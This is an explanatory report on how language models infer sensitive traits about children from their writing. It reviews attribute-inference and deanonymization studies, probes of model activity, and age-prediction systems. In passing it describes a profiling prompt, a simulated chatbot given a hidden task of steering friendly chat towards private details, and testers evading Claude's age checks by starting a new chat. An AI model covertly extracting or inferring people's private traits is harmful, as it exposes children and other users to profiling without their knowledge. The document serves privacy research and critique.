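# Language models inferring sensitive traits about children from their writing

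## What it means to infer a trait from a child's writing

Trait inference means estimating a personal characteristic that a writer did not state, from what they wrote and how they wrote it. People do this when they read a letter from a stranger. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, and children now write to them often. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimates that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, based on a survey of 2,004 children aged eight to seventeen (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). Among those who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

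A child who writes about homework often writes about other things as well. An invented ten-year-old might type this:

> On Tuesdays I go to my nans becuase mum is on nights. We get the tram to the caff and I do my homwork till it shuts. The words keep moving about so I drawed a dragon insted. I dint sleep much.

The child says that they spend Tuesdays at their nan's, their mum works nights, they take a tram to a café and stay until it closes, the words on the page seem to move, they drew a dragon instead of doing the homework, and they slept little. The passage doesn't state the child's age, town, diagnosis, mood, first language or household income, but a reader can still form a view on each of them.

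| Trait | Cues | What a reader might guess | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Homework, the dragon, "drawed", the spelling | A primary-school child | An older pupil who finds spelling hard |
| Location | "Mum", "nans", "caff", the tram | A British city with trams, such as Sheffield or Nottingham | Melbourne, which has trams, mums and nans |
| Disability | Words that move, the spelling | Dyslexia | Poor eyesight, tiredness, ordinary mistakes |
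| Mental state | Little sleep, abandoned homework | Anxiety or low mood | A late night, a noisy street |
| First language | "Drawed" | A child still learning English | A native speaker, since many of them say "drawed" too |
| Family circumstances | Night shifts, nan's, homework in a café | A lone mother, little money, no quiet room at home | A father who also works; a nan who runs the café |

The child is fictional, so none of these guesses has a right answer, but the table shows how weak each cue is on its own. A cue is a feature of the text, such as a spelling error, a place word or a mention of a routine, that changes the probability that the child has a trait. A model can weigh many cues together. All six traits in the table are sensitive, meaning that their exposure or misuse can disadvantage a child.

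### Disclosure, memorisation and identification

A writer discloses a characteristic by stating it outright. If the child had written "I have dyslexia", a tutor that mentioned dyslexia in its reply would be using a disclosure. The line between disclosure and inference is not always clear. Anyone who knows the idiom would understand "Mum is on nights" to mean that the mother works night shifts, so it seems fair to call that a disclosure. It would be an inference to conclude that she is a nurse, or that she is raising the child alone.

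*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two "hops". The first extracts explicit facts from a message, and the second derives further attributes from those facts. In the paper's example, a woman asks ChatGPT to help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model with general knowledge of workplaces can plausibly infer something about all three. The paper also describes the mutual information between the text and the inferred attribute, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, as low. This wording is loose, because if a reader can recover the trait from the text, the two do share information. The trait has little overlap with the literal content of the words.

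Other researchers define inference more widely. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied an adversary who tries both to extract and to infer attributes from people's posts. An accuracy figure under that definition can include some attributes that writers stated outright, which are easier to get right.

Memorisation, unlike inference, means repeating text from the training data. If a company trained a model on the passage, a stranger could type "On Tuesdays I go to my nans" months later and get the rest back word for word. That leak could happen only because the passage was in the training data. Staab and colleagues point out that inference works on any text that someone gives a model. In one of their examples, a forum comment mentions being stuck at a nasty intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the commuter in Melbourne,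 where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the test set of Reddit profiles, and found nothing memorised beyond a few common web addresses and quotations.

A model can repeat text exactly without having memorised it. An AI tutor that replies "so you did your homework at the caff" is echoing the child. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of chatbots told to "repeat after me", which will copy both a line of *Star Trek* that was probably in their training data and original prose that was not. An exact copy is therefore not evidence of memorisation without a comparison to how well the model reproduces similar text from outside its training data.

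Identification means working out who the writer is. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

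A ten-year-old with nothing published online has some protection from being identified, though not much, because identification can also start from traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, linked pseudonymous accounts by having models extract identity-relevant features from each profile, search for similar profiles, and reason over the best matches. Someone who already has a class list needs far less than the open internet, and might be able to pick out one child in thirty from an approximate age, a tram line and a mother who works nights.

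### From typing to reply

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a piece of writing with likely next words. *How do the Large Language Models powering Khanmigo work?*, a help page from Khan Academy, the American non-profit that runs the AI tutor Khanmigo, gives roughly this account. The program cuts the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of calculation. The numbers inside the layers are the model's internal activity. The program then calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

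An AI tutor is a product built around such a model, with a chat window, standing instructions on how to teach, and usually some filters and records. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England updated in January 2026, groups personal tutors with other chatbots that answer questions and guide learners through tasks. Under these standards, they should begin with hints and withhold a full solution until the learner has made a genuine attempt.

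In a typical product, the child presses send and the platform's server receives the passage. A moderation classifier, a smaller program that sorts messages into acceptable and worrying, may check it. The platform then combines its standing instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation, any notes from past sessions, and the new passage into a prompt. Often it sends this prompt to a different company, which runs the model. The reply may pass through another filter before it appears on the child's screen.

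All of that is processing, even if nobody keeps any of the text afterwards. Whether a guess that exists only for those few seconds can wrong the child is a separate question.

In *How is my child's privacy and security protected*, Khan Academy promises that, for pupils in its school partnerships, names and personal information do not go to the model's provider and the provider may not train on student data. The promise matters, but the passage contains no name to withhold, and whoever runs the model could still make every guess in the table.

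The Department for Education expects products for learners to log prompts and responses, and to alert local supervisors when a disclosure points to a possible safeguarding problem. Khan Academy lets users view Khanmigo conversations for up to 365 days after they end, and may keep conversations for up to two years if its moderation flags them. Copies in its research databases can be kept for two years after the study that used them ends.

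Ordinary use does not change the model, so a tutor can carry information about a child from one session to the next only if its platform saves something and adds it to a later prompt. Khanmigo's "User Insights", which Khan Academy describes as chat summaries, other summaries derived from chats, and interests, may be kept until someone deletes the account. If the platform summarized the passage as "struggles with reading", that note could still affect lessons after the line about moving words was deleted, and nobody could then check it against what the child wrote. The Department for Education wants products to remember a learner's inputs only where they are directly relevant to learning or where monitoring requires it. A note about reading difficulty would probably meet that standard.

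Other designs keep less of the conversation. Khan Academy also offers Khanmigo Lite, which runs inside ChatGPT. Khan Academy doesn't store those conversations, but the text goes through OpenAI's product. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) outlines a tutor for children under 13 that shows parents discussion topics and safety alerts instead of full transcripts, and that isn't retrained on children's conversations unless a parent or guardian agrees.

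### Latent, expressed and acted-on inference

A guess about the child can exist at different points along this path, and it may never reach the screen.

Latent inference is information about a trait that is present in the model's internal activity but not stated in its output. Suppose the tutor answers the passage with "A dragon! What is it guarding?" The reply doesn't mention age. But the model would still have made a latent inference if a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a trait from internal activity, could detect "primary-school child" while the model composed the reply.

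An expressed inference is a guess that is stated or plainly implied in the model's output, such as "Words that move about can be a sign of dyslexia, and lots of children have it."

An acted-on inference is a guess about a child that changes what the model or platform does for them, whether or not it states the guess. For example, a tutor might treat a child as dyslexic and replace the written exercise with shorter sentences and pictures, without giving a reason. A reply can both express an inference and act on it. A reply can also appear to act on an inference when it doesn't. If a child complains that the words are moving, the tutor can enlarge the text in response to the complaint without inferring that the child is dyslexic.

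Latent inference is the hardest of these to establish. In 2024, researchers trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined those results with a simple classifier that used only short runs of words and letters from the conversations, without a language model. The classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played users' wording made the traits plain, so the probes' accuracy neither established nor ruled out that the model had built a representation of the person. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested probes on conversations from people who had reported their own characteristics. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always guessing the same answer on nearly all the datasets.

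Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal activity and observing the effect. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models multiple-choice questions about the user, compressed the activity behind the answers into 128 numbers, then altered those numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifted travel suggestions towards cheaper options. The same edits also flipped 37% of answers about untargeted attributes, so the method is imprecise. Still, it suggests that what a model infers about its user, whether correct or not, can affect the responses the user gets.

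A model can also contain information that has no such effect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two signals of gender in a message, a writing style associated with women or men and the name at the end. Probes could detect both in the models' activity, with scores of more than 0.97 for style and 0.72 for the name, but only style changed the models' output. None of these four studies set out to examine children's writing, so they help explain how models work but don't show how often a tutor acts on guesses about a child.

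### Who might do the inferring

The tutor's own model is the most obvious system to make these inferences, and it may make some that nobody asked for. The platform's classifiers infer traits on purpose. The Department for Education expects learner-facing products to detect distress from signs that include negative emotional cues in language, phrases of isolation, and spikes in night-time use. A child who mentioned depression would be disclosing it, but a product can only guess at distress from an emotional cue. A product that follows the standards in England therefore has to infer something about a child's mental state, and would have to consider lines such as "I dint sleep much".

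Schools can read the text too. Khan Academy tells each child with access to Khanmigo that their parents or guardians can see the chat history, as can their teacher and school administrator if they have one. A teacher has information that the model lacks, such as the child's attendance, last year's reading scores and who picks the child up from school. This information may allow the teacher to decide from a weak cue in the writing whether the child has a trait, or to dismiss the cue.

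The last group is third parties who hold transcripts, for research or other purposes. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026) is an open dataset whose first version contains 4,654 mathematics transcripts from the tutoring service UPchieve, released to support research on teaching and better AI systems for learning. Removing names from transcripts like these would not by itself remove clues such as a mention of a tram or a night shift. Staab and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and inserted each person's text into a fixed prompt, so anyone with the files could ask about a trait that the platform had never considered. They also simulated a chatbot with a hidden second task of steering friendly conversation towards private details. The Department for Education rules out prompting for personal disclosures of that kind.

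### Terms for judging a guess

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Precision is the share of flagged writers who have the trait. Recall is the share of writers with the trait whom the system flags. Coverage is the share of texts for which a model gives an answer other than "uncertain".

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils have a reading disability, a base rate of 10%. Answering "no disability" every time would be right for 900 pupils, so the majority baseline is 90%. Now suppose a system reads the pupils' writing and flags 150 of them, 70 correctly. Its recall is 70% and its precision is about 47%, so more than half of the flagged pupils do not have the disability. The system is right about 890 pupils in all, so its accuracy is 89%,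 which is lower than the baseline even though the baseline identifies none of the pupils with a disability.

Such lopsided groups are common in real data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports large imbalances for many attributes, so its researchers trained a second set of probes on equal-sized groups. Low coverage can also inflate accuracy, because a model that answers only when the cues are strong will look more accurate than one that has to answer every time. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or higher, but that figure excludes every text on which its confidence was lower.

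## How language models work out traits from text

A reader who guesses that the child in the passage lives in Sheffield is using two kinds of cue. Topic cues come from what the child writes about, such as the tram or a mother who works nights. Style cues come from the child's spelling, grammar and register (how formal the wording is). "Caff" is both, because it refers to a café and is informal British English. Each cue shifts the probability that the child lives in Sheffield, but none settles it. The size of the shift depends on how common the cue is among children who have the trait and among children who don't.

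### Bayes' rule for one writer

Bayes' rule gives the size of that shift. If T is the trait and C is the cue, then:

P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the base rate, P(C | T) is the probability that a writer with the trait produces the cue, and P(T | C) is the probability that a writer who produces the cue has the trait.

In an invented example, 10% of pupils live in cities with trams. When a tutor asks pupils to write about their week, half of those in tram cities mention a tram, and so do 2% of the others, perhaps after a day trip. Among 1,000 pupils, 100 live in tram cities and 50 of them mention a tram. Of the other 900, 18 do. Since 50 of the 68 pupils who mention a tram live in tram cities, a mention raises the probability that a pupil lives in one from 10% to about 74%.

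A system that placed all 68 children in tram cities would be wrong about 18 of them. This result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of pupils lived in tram cities, mentioning a tram would raise the probability that a child lived in one to about 20%. Not mentioning a tram is weak evidence that a child lives elsewhere. With the original numbers, a child who describes their week without mentioning one has about a 5% chance of living in a tram city.

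### Many weak cues

The calculation is easier to extend when written as odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Children in tram cities are 25 times as likely as other children to mention a tram, so a mention multiplies the odds by 25, giving 25 to 9, or 74% again.

Few cues are as strong as that. Suppose a cue, such as a regional word for a bread roll, is only 1.5 times as common among children in tram cities as among other children. One such cue raises the probability from 10% to 14%. Five raise it to 46%, and ten to about 86%. Over a year of homework, a child could easily supply ten without writing a message that looked revealing. This requires the cues to be combined, either because the platform includes earlier text or notes in later prompts or because someone reads the saved transcripts together.

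Multiplying like this works only if each cue adds something new. A child who types "becuase" in ten sessions has one spelling habit, and a system that counted it ten times would become very confident from little evidence. The tram and the café in the passage are also part of the same Tuesday routine, so the evidence they provide overlaps.

### Where a model gets its probabilities

A language model learns to predict the next words of a text. Who is writing affects which words come next, so a model that learns to associate "hook turn" with Melbourne will predict better. If a prompt then asks where the writer lives, the model answers by predicting words in the same way. It doesn't look up tram statistics and apply Bayes' rule. That rule describes how an ideal guesser would use the cues, and a model's answers may or may not come close to that ideal.

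An experiment by Staab and colleagues suggests that GPT-4 had learned many of the relevant statistics. The researchers gave it a few census facts about each of 1,000 foreign-born people in New York and asked it to infer a missing one, such as income from area, occupation, marital status, citizenship and sex. For income, gender and place of birth, GPT-4 nearly matched classifiers they had trained on about 100,000 census records. The model had no prose to interpret, so it must have relied on general knowledge of which characteristics go together.

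### The founding study

Most later work builds on the same paper's main experiment, from 2023. It used 520 randomly sampled public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers drew the comments from 381 forums that they expected to contain personal information. They read every profile and labelled as many of eight attributes as they could, rating how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to work out. They could see forum names, which the models could not, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

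The prompt described the model as an "expert investigator" with years of experience in online profiling and proposed a guessing game. It included the dated comments and instructed the model to reason step by step about both content and language and to give three guesses per attribute, in order of likelihood. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Smaller models were less accurate. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 scored 51%, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 66%.

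| Attribute | Labels scored | Stated outright in the text | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 47 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 19 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 37 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 71 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 44 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 43 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 32 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 10 | 62.5% |

An age guess counted as correct if it fell within five years of the writer's true age. That margin is sensible for adults, but it would count a guess of fourteen as correct for a nine-year-old.

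The speed and price were the more alarming results. Two people spent 112 hours over a week labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes, running eight queries at a time, and cost about $20. Profiling had once required someone willing to spend an afternoon on it, but now anyone could run it on a whole database.

The 85.5% average includes 303 cases, out of 1,066 scored, in which the writer had stated the attribute outright, so the model didn't have to infer it. Excluding them would probably lower the average but not overturn the result. For the five attributes on which the researchers reported accuracy by difficulty, GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time when the writer had stated the answer and about 78% of the time at the next two levels of difficulty.

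The headline figure also covers only cases in which a human reader felt reasonably sure of the answer. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible guesses, but the researchers scored only 1,066, about a quarter. The figure therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have been right about the rest, where the text may have held no useful cue and a model told to guess would have guessed anyway.

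The labels were also judgements by readers of the same comments, so if a cue misled the researchers and GPT-4 in the same way, the study counted GPT-4's answer as correct. The researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the data, and the two sets of labels agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those. Agreement among readers is weaker evidence than a check against the facts. A separate test used a competition dataset that came with its own gender labels. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users, given 100 tweets from each. Half of the users in that dataset were women, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

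### Newer models and real chatbot logs

Later models have not obviously improved on GPT-4 at this task. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the 525 synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues released in place of the Reddit profiles, which they kept private. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same comments without any defense. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, since GPT-4 was also given the question that each comment answered. The comments may not contain enough information for anyone to score much higher. Both newer models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do with richer text.

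Real conversations with chatbots are closer to what a tutor sees. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of the messages users wrote. The researchers then removed the personal information and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer the users' traits. Its weighted F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 and gives larger groups more weight.

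The model did much worse on some groups than those averages suggest. It classed half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users in America or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone over 45. The researchers read 600 of its explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes. It took technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and modern interests as a sign that they were young. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model had the wrong probabilities. Plenty of Nigerians write fluent English, so fluency should barely change the odds. This kind of error doesn't shrink as a user writes more, because every fluent message pushes the guess in the same direction.

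Systems much simpler than a language model can also pick up some signal about a writer's traits. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them, separately for each forum. The classifiers predicted whether writers were male or female, lived in the US, and were under 25. Averaged across forums, their F1 scores were about 0.25 higher than those from always guessing the most common answer. With two groups of equal size, always giving one answer scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores about 0.5, so a gain of 0.25 would put the classifiers around 0.58, only slightly better than a coin toss.

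Obvious topic cues were less useful than one might expect. Gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. Several traits were easy to predict in forums about money, but some of this apparent inference relied on direct disclosures such as "I'm a single male".

### How far this carries over to children

Almost everything above concerns adults or text that a model generated in the role of an adult. The forums in the 2023 study included r/teenagers, r/GCSE and r/middleschool, so some of the writers were probably under 18, but the researchers did not report separate results for them. Attribute inference as a whole is a small field. *Position* (2025), a review of privacy research on language models, found that 5.8% of published work addressed indirect attribute inference, much of it on older techniques.

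Long posting histories make adults only slightly easier to profile than children. The 520 profiles were typically under 4,000 characters, and the longest ran to about four and a half pages. A child who used a tutor every week would pass that length within a term.

The content of the child's writing is a bigger difference. The Reddit researchers picked forums where people talk about themselves, whereas a lot of tutoring consists of messages such as "is it 3/4" and "idk". Agarwalla and Sayer found introversion harder to predict from the short, jokey, slangy comments on r/teenagers than from the long arguments in political forums. A tutor that asks a child to write stories or explain their feelings would collect far more cues than one that checks fractions.

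The same cue can also mean different things in adults' and children's writing. "I drawed a dragon" might suggest limited schooling or a second language if an adult wrote it, but it is ordinary for a seven-year-old. A model trained mostly on adults' text could learn an association that holds for adults but not for children, much like the one between fluent English and Americans.

The eight attributes tested only partly apply to children. Relationship status and occupation hardly apply to a ten-year-old. Age and location do apply, and income has some bearing on family circumstances, although the child may know little about it. The 85% figure does not cover disability, mental state or first language, which were not tested. It is good evidence that models can combine scattered cues about a stranger cheaply and quickly, but it is close to useless as an estimate of how accurately they infer a child's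 traits.

### Location

Location is one of the easier traits to infer from adults' writing. GPT-4's 86.2% accuracy on location in the Reddit study was for free-text answers, usually a city, and "Ohio" did not count as correct for someone in Cleveland. Some cues were obscure. One invented example, modelled on a real comment, is about saving money on a transit ticket near Stanley Park, which indicates that the writer is in Vancouver. In another, local slang and a mention of hawker centres point to Singapore.

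GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right after the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that masks places, organisations, events and dates, so place names were only part of the evidence. Yan and colleagues found that a smaller model, Llama-2-13B, which is weak by present standards, located the writers of 74% of the synthetic comments. In the chatbot logs, the guess at a user's country usually stopped changing within the first 5% of that user's history.

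To infer a writer's location, a language model needs information about where places are. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's internal activity. *How High Is 0.6?* compared those probes with a program that used only the letters in each name. For places across the world, the letters explained 61% of the variation in coordinates, and the probes captured roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the rest. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the letters. Llama-2 seems to have had usable information about where places are in the world, but the comparison didn't show that it had any about where they are within the city. Much stronger models have appeared since.

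No published study seems to have tested how well a model can infer where a child lives from the child's own writing. Results for adults suggest that models can probably often identify the country, because children use many words specific to their country. A child who mentions being in P7 is almost certainly in Scotland or Northern Ireland, since schools in England and Wales number their years differently. The town is harder to infer. It helps that children write about a small area in detail, but they tend to call places "the park" and "my nans" instead of naming them.

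The platform often already knows the child's school, so a location guess matters more when it is made by someone who has only the text, such as the company that runs the model or a person who has obtained the transcripts.

### Reading traits from internal activity

Most of the studies above asked a model for a guess and scored the answer. Researchers can instead use probes to look for latent inference, and were doing so before ChatGPT appeared. In *You Are What You Write*, Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022) tried to recover the location, age and gender of online reviewers from the numbers that language models produced while processing their reviews. They recovered more from larger models trained on more text.

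The best-known probes for chatbots, on Llama-2-Chat-13B, scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users who were each assigned an age, gender, education or social class. The age groups included children under 13 and adolescents. The researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) to the end of each conversation and recorded Llama's activity at the last word. They then trained the probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the assigned label from that activity.

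Even in these made-up conversations, children and adolescents were hard to tell apart. When GPT-4 checked the text against the labels, its answer differed from the label in 12% of the conversations labeled by age, and more than half of those mismatches were between child and adolescent.

The researchers also showed 19 adults the probes' readings as they chatted. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were in the 18-to-64 age group. Guessing "adult, woman, college" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence that the probes could tell one kind of user from another, and it included no children.

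The simple text classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* nearly matched these probes, but its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. So it had partly learned how a particular model writes when it plays a child or a rich person.

A successful probe shows that a trained classifier can recover the trait from the model's activity. Since that activity comes from the text, the probe may only be detecting information that was already plain in the text and that the model had not yet discarded. To show that the model has inferred something, a probe has to predict the trait more accurately than a simple program that uses only the words.

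Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information. They shifted the activity towards one group or its opposite while the model answered 30 questions per trait, then asked GPT-4 to identify which answer was meant for which group. GPT-4 was right on every age question, which compared adolescents with older adults, and on 97% of the social class questions. When they set the user to low social class, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. One man in the live study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had wrongly classified him as a woman, which matched how it was treating him.

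Holmov and colleagues build this distinction into their method. They train on the model's own answers about the user, which may be wrong, so a good score means they have recovered what the model inferred. When the user is a child, that inference could be more useful to know than the truth, because an AI tutor that infers a much lower age than the pupil's real one will simplify the work accordingly.

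A model can also encode information before using it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied research-planning dialogues between model-played characters with four levels of expertise, which the model had to infer from the conversation. A probe could read a partner's expertise at an earlier stage of processing than the stage where it began to influence the reply. A probe applied at the wrong layer could therefore detect a trait that the model is not yet acting on.

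Only one of the probing studies discussed here used young people's own writing. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, to score persuasive essays by American school pupils. They found that its internal activity only weakly predicted the pupils' gender, ethnicity, disability status, economic background and status as English learners. Real pupils answering a set question apparently reveal much less than role-played users instructed to be recognisable. However, XLNet is much smaller than the models behind today's AI tutors, and Plant and colleagues' finding about size suggests that a larger model might retain more from the same essays.

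## Inferring that a writer is a child

Several AI companies now deliberately estimate their users' ages and tell them so, whereas an AI tutor might guess at a child's health or home life without anyone having asked it to. The companies want to give children a more restricted product than adults get, and they can't rely on sign-up forms because a child can enter any date of birth. Most of their systems estimate only whether a user is under 18, so they put a seven-year-old in the same group as a seventeen-year-old.

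### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) set out a plan for ChatGPT to estimate whether each user was over or under 18, treat doubtful cases as under 18, and give adults a way to prove their age. OpenAI acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to estimate age. It did not list the signals the system would use.

OpenAI rolled out its age-prediction system to ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four signals the system uses, and the current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

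| Stage | Signals that OpenAI listed |
|---|---|
| Plan, September 2025 | None |
| Rollout, January 2026 | How long the account has existed, usual times of day, usage patterns over time, the age the user stated |
| Current help page | General topics of conversation, times of day, how and when the user is active, how long the account has existed |

Of the signals OpenAI currently lists, only the topics a user discusses come from their writing. A child who logs on at four o'clock every weekday gives the system a cue whatever they type. The list doesn't include spelling or grammar, so "drawed" and "becuase" would not count as listed signals, though a mention of homework might. OpenAI presents the list as examples, so the system may use other signals too.

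A prediction can override the date of birth that a user gave, and since August 2026 it has also determined which version of the product the user gets. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version for users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. A ten-year-old who gave a false date of birth would presumably get that version too, if the system detected that they were under 18.

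ChatGPT for Teens limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the model should not use romantic language, imply that it has feelings or call itself a friend. Parents who link their accounts can receive safety notifications, but none arrived in the crisis conversations described in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026).

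ChatGPT also acts on its age prediction when it helps with schoolwork. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, it can steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. To do this, the system has to infer why the teenager is asking as well as their age. An adult student mistaken for a teenager could get guiding questions when they wanted an answer. When OpenAI moves an account out of the adult version, it emails the user and prompts them to verify their age.

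Adults can contest the prediction through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. The selfie check is therefore also a guess, based on the person's face instead of their behaviour. OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it, and it suggests verification to people who don't want their age predicted at all, though they must then share personal information with Persona. Users can also email OpenAI to object, or do nothing and keep the teen version.

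Mistaking a child for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse. A fifteen-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to complain, and a parent can't verify the child's age because OpenAI allows only the account holder to do it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom saw the verification step as an invasion of privacy. Such complaints are a poor measure of how many children the system mistakes for adults.

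OpenAI gave no error rate with the plan, the rollout, the August launch or the help page. The only available figure comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's plan, now postponed indefinitely, for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the 12% is a share of minors, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI says it keeps refining the age model, so the figure may be out of date. There is no matching figure for adults misclassified as minors.

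### Google, Character.AI and Anthropic

Google also estimates age from behaviour. According to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, its model uses signals such as the kinds of information a person has searched for and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched. For users who seem to be under 18, Google filters explicit search results and stops personalising ads on Search and YouTube. It also emails these users, and any who are adults can verify their age.

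Google has used such a model in Europe since 2020, according to its *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*. Google applies basic protections until it is confident that a user is an adult, and it runs the model when a user declares that they are 18 or older.

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, went further. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce a new system for sorting users by age. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also lists the restriction. The company's own model estimates age from the types of characters a person chooses, along with other data, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report from The Verge. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor would lose the product's main function, at least until they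 proved their age.

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. If someone gives a lower age in conversation, a classifier flags it for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. That classifier relies on users disclosing their age, but Anthropic has said it is developing another to infer that a user is underage from subtler signs in conversation. Claude already does something similar at times. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude often asks users to confirm their age before it discusses sensitive subjects, and can use earlier messages to decide whether to ask. These checks were inconsistent, and testers could get around them by starting a new chat.

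### Detecting a minor from the conversation alone

Most of those systems can draw on an account's history, but a tutor embedded in another company's app may have only the conversation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well a language model can recognise a minor from the conversation alone. Their benchmark, published in October, contains 8,328 dialogues in Chinese.

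No child wrote any of the dialogues in the benchmark. The researchers generated 4,338 from anonymised requests for emotional support, and 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or exams. They labelled the study-related dialogues by syllabus, so a dialogue built from a school textbook counted as a minor's. That part of the benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model can tell school material from material for a university course or professional exam. A real adult might also ask about school material, for example to relearn algebra or help a daughter with it.

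The adults were deliberately hard to tell from minors. Some were university students, and others were young adults with problems much like a teenager's. The 1,665 test dialogues, split almost evenly between minors and adults, never directly stated age or school stage. The training dialogues included such statements, so a system could not succeed on the test by learning to spot them.

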